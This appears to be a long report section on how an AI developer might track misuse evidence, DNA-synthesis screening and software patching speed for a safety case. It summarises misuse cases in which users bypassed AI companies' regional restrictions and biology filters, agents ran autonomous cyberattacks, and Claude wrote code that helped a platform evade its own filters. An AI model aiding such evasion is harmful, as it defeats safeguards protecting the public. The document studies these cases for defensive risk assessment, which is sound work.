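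In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive change in how the industry maintains its software.

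Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of harm. But a month without attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to learn what a new model can do and to complete the other steps. For P3, the developer should rely on its own tests of new models and treat the absence of attacks as a separate, slower source of evidence.

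## Using developers' reports on misuse

AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their products. The hypothetical developer can use these reports to learn what attackers actually do, whereas tests of open-weight models show what attackers could do with those models. The reports are mainly relevant to P1, the number of serious attempts, and P2, a novice's need for sustained help.

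### How companies produce the reports

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies. It published the case in September without naming the institutions or countries.

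Other investigations begin with a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that started with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from a group that investigates the mercenary organisation Wagner.

Attribution (working out who is behind the accounts) is often uncertain. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for armed drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The group claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes operatives who used ChatGPT to write internal reports and asked it to find incidents they could take credit for. What users tell a chatbot about their plans or successes may therefore be false.

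The reports are less useful for the other premises. They appear too late to test P4, the premise that a jailbreak lasts at most seven days, so the developer needs direct monitoring of the kind described in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. They contain almost nothing on P5, because AI companies usually do not see the orders that DNA suppliers receive.

For P3, the hacking results for Kimi K3 had suggested that a distilled model might lack the skills that developers of closed models filter. But Anthropic's own research, described in its September report, found that such a model can help with dangerous biology even when the copied answers contain little about it. The hypothetical developer should test distilled models itself before relying on either result.

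### Comparing the companies' reports

| Company | Period covered | Choice of cases | Description of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | The most notable and novel cases | Speed, scale and depth of an operation |
| OpenAI | Cases since February 2024, recently often one per post | Case studies, with many scams and influence operations | Gains in efficiency; audience reached |
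| Google | Usually the months since the last report | Trends and examples from several sources | Gains in productivity; degree of automation |

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Google can therefore learn about attackers who never use Gemini. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported on a method of stealing data and delivering malware, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later described the same method in an operation it had found on Claude.

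None of these descriptions of uplift can go directly into the formula for U. Anthropic defines uplift as the harm done with AI beyond what would have been done without it, which is close to the formula's meaning. But it then discusses speed, scale and depth, and an attacker who works twice as fast does not necessarily do twice as much harm. Estimating the additional harm requires knowing how much the same attacker would have done without the model.

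The best shared measure is a six-category scale of how far false content spreads, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use for influence operations. Anthropic put the Central African operation in category four, and OpenAI put the Russian think-tank operation in category five. The reports have no equivalent for biological misuse, where the harm the developer cares about has not happened.

### How autonomous attacks spread

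In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to carry out attacks with a large degree of autonomy. Anthropic described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated was working in this way. Typically, a lead AI agent divides the job into parts and gives them to other agents, which search for weaknesses, break in and collect data in parallel. The September 2026 report includes these cases:

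- One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in spring 2026, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.
- Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

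Anthropic says the cases were unconnected, so they show that the method has become common, but not that the criminals learned it from the Chinese group. Several of the operations also used free, downloadable frameworks such as PentAGI, which do much of the same work.

Google's evidence supports this. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server an attacker had left exposed. The software on it compared versions of web applications from before and after a security update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals were using another free framework, ARTEX, and that people with minimal technical expertise could now run complex attacks on several targets at once.

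More automation does not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. AI increased how much work one person could do, but people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data, and the attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software.

### The biological cases

The September report covers seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and illicit distillation. Biological misuse takes up about ten pages, compared with 37 for cyber operations. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform.

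All five biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their research could lead to vaccines or medicines, but it could also help someone make a dangerous biological agent. The scientists or the services they used had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had hidden what they were working on.

The filters had mixed success. In the grant application case, they blocked the requests Anthropic examined. A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with older, weaker models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also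 let through most of the work on toxins in the remaining two cases, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Unlike the five chosen cases, this search covered a defined period and group of users, so repeating it could show whether the number of such efforts was rising. The search does not estimate how many people are trying to make a weapon.

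### Changes to P1 and P2

Suppose the owner of P1 adds the 35 research efforts to the 20 attempts suggested by police records. The total of 55 exceeds the limit of 40, so the developer would conclude that P1 had failed, largely because of civilian research. But the September report does not support changing the estimate of 20.

P1's owner watches the number of accounts banned for misuse, but this is a poor guide to the number of attackers. In the third biological case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The owner should therefore count people or groups instead, and count suspicious research separately from attempts to build a weapon.

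The important finding for P2 is that individuals now carry out attacks that used to need a team. Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that skill in organising AI agents now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. If the same were true in biology, a novice might hand much of the planning to agents and need less than three weeks of guidance.

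This is weak evidence about the three weeks. An agent can try an attack on a computer, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas a laboratory experiment may take days and must be done by hand. None of the biological cases involved a novice, and the quickly written grant application was for a laboratory that already had specialist facilities. But the finding exposes a gap in P2's evidence, because the biologists the developer interviewed were thinking of a person asking a chatbot questions. Testing novices with agents would take little effort compared with the harm that could result from being wrong.

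| Premise | Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Definition of a serious attempt | None | Evidence of intent to make a weapon, plus a practical step such as buying materials |
| P1 | Indicator | New plots in police and court records; accounts banned for misuse | New plots in police and court records; people or groups behind banned accounts, with suspicious research counted separately |
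| P2 | Evidence | Interviews with biologists | The same interviews, marked as not covering AI agents |
| P2 | Indicator | Harmless practice tasks after one day of unfiltered help | The same tasks, plus a version in which novices can use agents |

The numerical limits in both premises stay the same.

### What the reports leave out

Anthropic says its published cases are not typical of misuse. A developer cannot calculate a rate of misuse from cases chosen because they were new. A method may even disappear from the reports as it becomes more common, because it is no longer worth a case study. When reports of a technique stop, attackers may have abandoned it, or they may have adopted it widely.

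AI companies also cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic knew that one Chinese weapons researcher was running such a model only because the researcher connected it to software built with Claude. Someone who used the open-weight model alone would not appear in any developer's records. Even on its own service, a company may have agreed not to keep a customer's data. The platform in the first biological case used a service with such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

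Misuse often continues elsewhere after a ban. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days, and set the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation had returned, and also used other companies' video tools. If one company's count of banned groups falls, P1's owner should check whether the groups have moved to a competitor before recording an improvement.

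Publication also takes time. Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage operation came out about two months after the operation was detected. In several of the biological cases, Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 but didn't publish the cases until 10 September, up to nine months after activity that took place in December 2025. The hypothetical developer could learn of such findings sooner by joining the private exchanges in which companies share them. It should date each item by when the activity took place, so that it doesn't mistake old attacks for a new wave.

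### What zero detections mean

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. It says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have lacked access to Mythos, or used the models without Anthropic noticing. When a company reports finding no misuse, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched.

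The hypothetical developer can work out how much its own silence is worth. Suppose it finds no attempt to make a biological weapon in a year. If cases turn up independently of one another at a steady average rate, and λ is the expected number of detections in a year, the chance of detecting none is

P(0) = e^(−λ)

A 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a year without detections would happen only one time in twenty:

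e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

Zero detections are therefore compatible with an average of up to about three detections a year. To bound the number of attempts, the developer also needs *d*, the probability of detecting any given attempt. The expected number of detections is *d* times the expected number of attempts, so the upper bound on attempts is about 3/*d* a year.

This *d* is the probability that an attacker uses the developer's model, multiplied by the probability that the developer catches an attacker who does. If a fifth of attackers use the model and the developer catches half of those, *d* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the upper bound is 30 attempts a year.

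| Probability of detecting an attempt (*d*) | Upper bound on expected attempts a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 7.5% | 40 |
| 2.5% | 120 |

P1 allows 40 attempts a year, so a silent year supports it only if *d* is at least 7.5%. Six silent months would support it only if *d* were at least 15%, because the developer would have to expect the same three detections from 20 attempts instead of 40.

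The bound also depends on P3. If a strong open-weight model draws attackers away and only one in twenty still uses the developer's product, *d* falls to 2.5% and the bound rises to 120, even though the developer's count is still zero.

The developer can estimate part of *d* by paying people to imitate attackers on its platform without warning the investigators. If the investigators catch three out of 30, the estimate is 10%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Even if every real attacker used the developer's product, the bound on attempts could be anywhere from 11 to about 140. The imitators would also have to be as careful as real attackers. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks the Russians were caught partly because they used AI to save themselves work, and a more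 cautious group might have escaped.

The calculation fails if detections are not independent. Attackers may share a method of avoiding detection, or a single fault may hide all of them, as could have happened when Anthropic's biological filters were off on its human-feedback platforms. Suppose, as an extreme case, that monitoring has a 10% chance of catching every attacker and a 90% chance of catching none. The average *d* is still 10%, but the chance of a year with no detections is at least 90% however many attackers there are, so such a year puts no useful upper limit on their number.

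The developer can apply this method to its own searches, but not to a competitor's published reports. A report may contain no biological cases only because the company chose other examples. Google (2026) made a more useful statement in February, when it said that it had not observed direct attacks by advanced state-backed or similar groups on frontier models or generative AI products. Turning that statement into a bound would still require knowing Google's detection rate.

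### Commercial incentives and inconsistent counts

A misuse report can also serve as advertising. Google promoted its own product for defending against automated attacks in the same message that announced its November 2026 findings. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it runs such programmes itself. Anthropic also accuses competitors of distillation.

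OpenAI also has an interest in some of the subjects it reports on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned. One aim was to stir up opposition to data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) says the operation achieved practically nothing.

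Companies also have reasons to keep misuse quiet, since disclosing it can embarrass them and attract regulators. Admissions that make a company look bad are therefore among the more credible parts of a report. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards missed some requests from a group in Yemen developing guided missiles, and that Claude wrote code for the platform that helped scientists avoid its filters. A claim that safeguards worked needs more checking, preferably by someone with access to the records.

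The companies' findings are hard to combine because their definitions differ. In November 2026, Google said it had seen, for the first time, attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses without human involvement. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal whose agents tested and exploited websites without supervision. Both statements can be true, because the companies see different attacks and may define "human involvement" differently. Treating the statements as one series would give the wrong date for the shift to attacks without human involvement.

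Developers' reports also mostly omit the total number of users or attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts used AI to write malware. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it does not show what share of all users or attackers used AI this way. The percentage could rise because more people wrote malware or because Anthropic got better at recognising it.

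### Combining reports from several sources

Independent evidence helps with some of these problems. Microsoft's report on CaptiveCrunch supports Anthropic's account of how the Russian espionage group stole data from hotel guests. Google found the automated attack software on an exposed server, so its evidence did not depend on one AI company's logs. The biological cases are much harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names, countries and agents for safety and to protect the scientists.

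Two reports are not independent if both began with the same tip. Anthropic and OpenAI share information with other companies, so several reports may describe a single discovery. P1's owner should record where each finding came from and count each discovery once.

If companies shared incident data in a common form, they could estimate how many attackers they had missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For two companies:

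estimated total = (groups found by A × groups found by B) / groups found by both

Suppose company A finds 12 groups and company B finds 10, and four of these groups are found by both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the companies have found 18, so about 12 remain undetected. The overlap also gives an estimate of *d*. Company A found four of B's 10 groups, which suggests that it detects about 40% of all groups.

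The method assumes that each company finds groups independently and that every group has the same chance of being found. If exchanging tips raised the overlap from four to eight, the estimate would fall to 15, although the real number of groups had not changed. Attackers who use only one company's product would push the estimate up, and those who use only open-weight models would not be counted. The estimate would still be more useful for P1 than a list of striking cases.

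For this to work, each record would need the dates of the activity and its detection, the number of people involved, the evidence of intent, the models used and whether an outside tip started the investigation. Companies would also need a secure way to recognise when their records describe the same group, without publishing its identity. Voluntary sharing might leave out the most embarrassing incidents, which is one argument for a legal duty to report them. Until such data exists, P1's owner can use the published reports to find new methods and improve definitions, but should not treat the number of reported cases as the number of attempts.

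## Tracking DNA synthesis screening and software patching

P5 assumes that defenders keep their present level of protection, so its owner needs data about the defenders. For biological weapons, the hypothetical developer tracks how many DNA orders suppliers screen. A developer whose safety case covered hacking would track how quickly organisations fix known software flaws. Screening tends to change over months or years, as laws and markets change, but one newly published software flaw can expose millions of computers in a day.

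### What DNA suppliers check, and who requires it

A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert reviews close matches. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. A 2024 US framework also asked suppliers to keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

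Companies began screening voluntarily. Industry leaders formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 executive order left the policy's future uncertain, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

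Under the funding condition, laboratories with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. The 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace these rules. In early September 2026, the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) still promised a new version on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

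Even at full strength, the condition gave suppliers that sold only to privately funded buyers no reason to screen. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from a Washington advocacy group, urges Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work. A Senate bill from January 2026 would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that companies would face audits and civil penalties of up to $750,000. In June, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a letter covered by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

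The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place biosecurity duties on sellers of synthetic DNA, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. P5's owner should check the law in all three places at each review. A legal duty makes suppliers less likely to drop screening when it becomes expensive, although it doesn't prove that they comply.

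### Why market share overstates protection

Good figures on adoption are scarce. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading US biotech firms already follow the standards in the Senate bill, but gives no number. The most familiar figure is the industry consortium's estimate that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This estimate is self-reported, and because it measures capacity, it does not show what share of suppliers screen or what share of orders they check.

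Suppose that 80% of suppliers do screen, and that someone approaches five of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance that at least one does not screen is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that one random choice does not | Chance that at least one of five does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% |

Real attackers don't choose suppliers at random. One who looks for a careless supplier may find one sooner, and one who knows little about the market may give up after a single refusal. A duty to report refused orders would also add protection that a screening rule alone lacks. Suppose a quarter of refusals led the police to the attacker. Each approach would then have a 20% chance of reaching a supplier that does not screen and a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of alerting the police. The attacker would have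 at most an even chance of finding such a supplier before the police stepped in, however many he was willing to try.

P5 counts orders, so it could be true even if four large suppliers took 90% of the orders and screened them all, while sixteen small ones screened nothing. The owner should therefore also record the share of suppliers that screen. Biosecurity specialists could place the register's test orders, using harmless sequences and with the authorities' agreement.

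Neither share measures how well the screening works. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that screening software could not reliably detect some proteins of concern after AI design tools had altered them. They helped develop and deploy updates that greatly improved detection. Screening can therefore get worse or better without any supplier changing its policy, and the developer's survey would have missed both changes. P5's owner should ask suppliers when their software was last tested against new kinds of sequence.

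### Time to exploit and time to patch

How well software is protected depends on how quickly the people who maintain computers install fixes compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws. Time to exploit runs from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. It is negative when the attack comes first, and security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day. Time to patch runs from the release of a fix to its installation. Some sources measure both times from when the flaw becomes public, which may be before or after the fix is released.

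Mandiant publishes the best-known series on time to exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) interprets the 2025 figure as evidence that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists.

A mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and one flaw 97 days before it, the mean would be (27 − 97) / 10 = −7 days. Mandiant's treatment of outliers has also affected the series. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* points out that the 2023 mean of 5 days excludes 15 outliers and would be 47 days with them. A median, published alongside the share of zero-days, would be a better indicator for a register.

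Verizon's annual breach report is the main source on how long organisations take to patch software. Much of its patching data concerns the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of flaws that attackers have already used. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records of repairs to flaws on this list.

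The median time to fix a listed flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). CISO Platform reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median organisation had 16 to deal with, up from 11. If only 26% were ever fully fixed, the 43-day median cannot cover all listed flaws. It probably covers only completed repairs, and so understates the delay. CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls the same 43 days a mean, so anyone who copies it into a register should check the original.

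Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches according to Verizon and 32% of intrusions according to Mandiant. These figures are close, but Verizon found that exploitation had become the most common way in for the first time, while Mandiant had already ranked it first for five years. The rankings may differ because Mandiant (2026) uses only its own investigations of targeted attacks, whereas Verizon combines data from many contributors. The owner of a software premise should therefore keep to one source.

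Neither company blames AI for most of the breaches in its latest data. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make it worse. The cause hardly matters for absolute risk, because an unpatched computer is exposed either way. To assess marginal risk, the developer needs to know how many more unpatched flaws attackers can exploit because of its model.

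### Working out the race

Suppose organisations patch at a steady rate, so that half the remaining systems get the fix in every period of *h* days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

exposed share = 0.5^(t/h)

With a half-life of 30 days, half of systems are still exposed after 30 days. If attackers need five days, 89% of systems (0.5^(5/30)) are still exposed when the attacks begin.

| Patching half-life | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 5 days | Exposed after 30 days |
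|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 7 days | 91% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 3% | Almost none |

Patching can take much less than 30 days when a flaw attracts attention. In July 2026, researchers published a chain of flaws in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that among organisations using WordPress, the share with a vulnerable server open to the internet fell from 25% to 10% within 24 hours, a half-life of about 18 hours. The share with any vulnerable copy fell only from 60% to 50%, a half-life of almost four days, presumably because organisations first patched the servers that attackers could reach.

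WordPress's security team had the unusual ability to force automatic updates. In *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), Wordfence therefore expected most sites to be safe despite a very high volume of attacks. An indicator based on attack attempts would have shown a crisis even while one based on vulnerable servers showed a rapid recovery.

The formula underestimates how long the last systems take to get a fix. It assumes that a system left unpatched for a month is as likely to get the fix tomorrow as one left unpatched for a day. In practice, careful organisations patch first, and many of the remaining systems belong to people who have forgotten them or cannot update them. The formula also does not help with zero-days, since every system is exposed until a fix exists.

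For a safety case about hacking, a version of P5 might read, with illustrative figures: "Until the end of 2027, at least half of the internet-facing systems affected by a critical flaw will have the fix within seven days." The WordPress case supports this statement, but Verizon's data suggests that less famous flaws take far longer to fix, so the owner would need to sample both kinds of flaw.

### The vulnerability wave of October 2026

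Between 16 and 23 October 2026, serious flaws became public in software that much of the internet uses. The most important were two in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language outsiders can identify. These two flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, several researchers, all using AI, had developed a way to exploit PHP over the preceding months. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install the fix immediately or go offline until they could, and many sites, including government ones, shut down temporarily.

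Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours. These figures come from Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, and are relayed in CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). The table gives dates for three of that month's flaws, taken from Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). Hacktron sells AI tools that find software flaws, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it takes most of these dates from the affected companies and CISA.

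| Software | Fix | First reported attack | Time to exploit | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | −4 days | 26 October |
| Brotli, a tool that decompresses web data | 21 October | 26 October | 5 days | 27 October |
| Plex Media Server, used mainly at home | Early August | 17 October | More than two months | 20 October |

Amazon recorded the first PHP attempt on decoy computers and does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw so early. The Plex attacks happened because many owners had not installed a fix, available since August, when a researcher published the details on 16 October.

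Confirmed damage from the PHP flaws was small compared with the number of attempts. One campaign took over 24 firewalls in four countries. Wiz, which monitors customers' cloud systems, had not seen a complete successful attack in its own data. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target, which slows down anyone without a leading AI model.

Wiz also found that the number of exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week, which implies a half-life of roughly 4.4 days. Yet nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. An attacker may need only one, so the number of organisations still exposed is the more cautious indicator.

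Some organisations could not simply install the PHP update. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that older versions received no official release, and that some prepackaged copies get the fix only after their maintainers rebuild them. Other organisations may not know they run PHP, because it is built into a product such as a firewall. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products. It listed 144 as fixed and was still investigating 354.

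### Whether the change will last

Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose through the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined data up to August. The one bad week could be a coincidence, since three of October's fixes appeared on the same day and anyone who had updated Plex in August already had the fix for its flaw.

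The number of exploited flaws also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. At the 2025 rate, Google would have counted about 85 in eight months. If each flaw were an independent event, the count would usually fall within about 20 of that, so 141 is hard to explain by chance. But exploited flaws can come in clusters, and Google warns that vendors' release schedules and individual attack campaigns can affect the monthly figures, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

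Most of the growth in exploited flaws came from flaws that already had a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives monthly averages of 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025, including 8 zero-days, and 18 in 2026, including 11 zero-days. The other flaws therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, and faster patching could have prevented many of those attacks. But there were 22 zero-days in August, and patching speed would matter less if that became normal.

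Attackers still exploit very few published software flaws. Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. A developer that assumed danger had doubled because disclosures had would greatly overstate the change.

The months after October provide weaker evidence. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports another critical flaw in November, this one affecting the programming language Java. It also covers outages at airlines, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, but the only recent failure that officials had publicly linked to AI was of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, which was installing fixes for a flaw that researchers had found with AI. On 1 December, *CISA Urges Agencies to Patch as AI Agents Speed Up Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reported a new warning to US agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

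The rise in disclosures is therefore well established, and a rise in exploitation is likely. Whether either rise is permanent depends partly on how many old flaws remain. One of October's flaws, in the software-development platform GitLab, had gone unnoticed for 12 years. If AI is mainly clearing a backlog of such old flaws, disclosures should eventually fall. Lambert expects disclosures to take a long time to level off.

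The owner of a software premise could decide now what would count as a further rise. At 18 exploited flaws a month, the three-month total should be about 54, and random variation would usually put it between 39 and 69. A count above 69 from November to January would suggest that October was part of a continuing increase. Because exploited flaws cluster, the owner should check whether a single product or campaign accounts for the excess.

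### How AI helps defenders

The AI tools that helped researchers find the PHP flaws also helped defenders respond. An OpenAI initiative called Patch the Planet led the team that developed the fixes. In the same month, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of which researchers had apparently found with Claude. Published counts probably understate the number of repairs, since cloud companies often don't announce when they fix flaws that AI finds in their own services.

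When a defender finds a flaw first, a potential zero-day gets a fix, which protects everyone who installs it promptly. Everyone else may be worse off for a while, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of publication.

AI has so far sped up finding flaws and writing fixes more than installing those fixes. Alpine Linux, a volunteer-run operating system project, upgraded its GitLab server to the wrong version before attackers targeted it in October. Its next upgrade did not fix the flaw either, because the project used a standard copy of a component that GitLab had repaired only in its own packages. CIS describes a related problem earlier in the process: programmes that pay people to report flaws have closed because they received more reports than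 they could handle.

If AI cuts the time to write a fix from ten days to one, but organisations still patch with a half-life of 30 days, 89% of systems will remain exposed five days after the fix is released. Automatic updates would help more than writing fixes faster, as they did for WordPress, though the trouble at the National Security Agency shows that rushed repairs can also cause failures. A developer that wants to support this premise could pay for testing and installing fixes as well as for finding more flaws.

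### Choosing the indicators

The main sources differ in how soon they would show a change. Verizon published its 2026 report in May, using incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). If it keeps to that calendar, the October wave will first appear in May 2027, after P5's review on 31 March. CISA's list is much faster. In the three October cases, it followed the first reported attack by one to nine days. But CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, so a slowdown in new entries might reflect a staff shortage.

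| Indicator and source | Delay | Denominator | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of DNA orders screened: the developer's own survey and test orders | Up to a year | Orders at the suppliers surveyed | Careful suppliers are more likely to answer; quality of screening not measured |
| Share of synthesis capacity: industry consortium | No fixed schedule | Commercial gene synthesis capacity | The industry's own estimate; benchtop machines left out |
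| Time to patch: Verizon | 7 to 18 months | Repair records for flaws on CISA's list | Probably omits unfinished repairs |
| Newly exploited flaws: CISA's list | 1 to 9 days in October 2026 | None; a count of flaws | Misses attacks that nobody detects; depends on CISA's staffing |
| Time to exploit: Mandiant | Yearly, for the previous calendar year | Flaws exploited in known attacks | Zero-days pull the mean down |
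| Flaws disclosed and exploited: Google Threat Intelligence Group | About a month | Publicly disclosed flaws | Undercounts flaws found by AI; monthly counts swing |
| Exposed machines after a major flaw: Wiz | Days | Cloud systems that Wiz can see | Covers famous flaws, which organisations patch fastest |

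## Setting the signal that forces a reassessment

An indicator is useful only if someone has decided which value will start a reassessment. The hypothetical developer has not yet chosen these values, so its register has no triggers. Water managers have worked on the same problem for longer. A flood barrier can take decades to plan and build, so they have to start on a replacement well before the old one becomes inadequate, without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

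### Tipping points, signposts and pathways

*Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change* (Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2010) starts with what Dutch water managers were trying to achieve, whereas most studies of climate change start with scenarios and then work out the effects. An adaptation tipping point is the amount of change at which the current strategy can no longer meet its objectives. According to a summary by Land Portal, the study looked for such points in flood defence, drinking water supply and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and examined how long each strategy would last under different climate scenarios.

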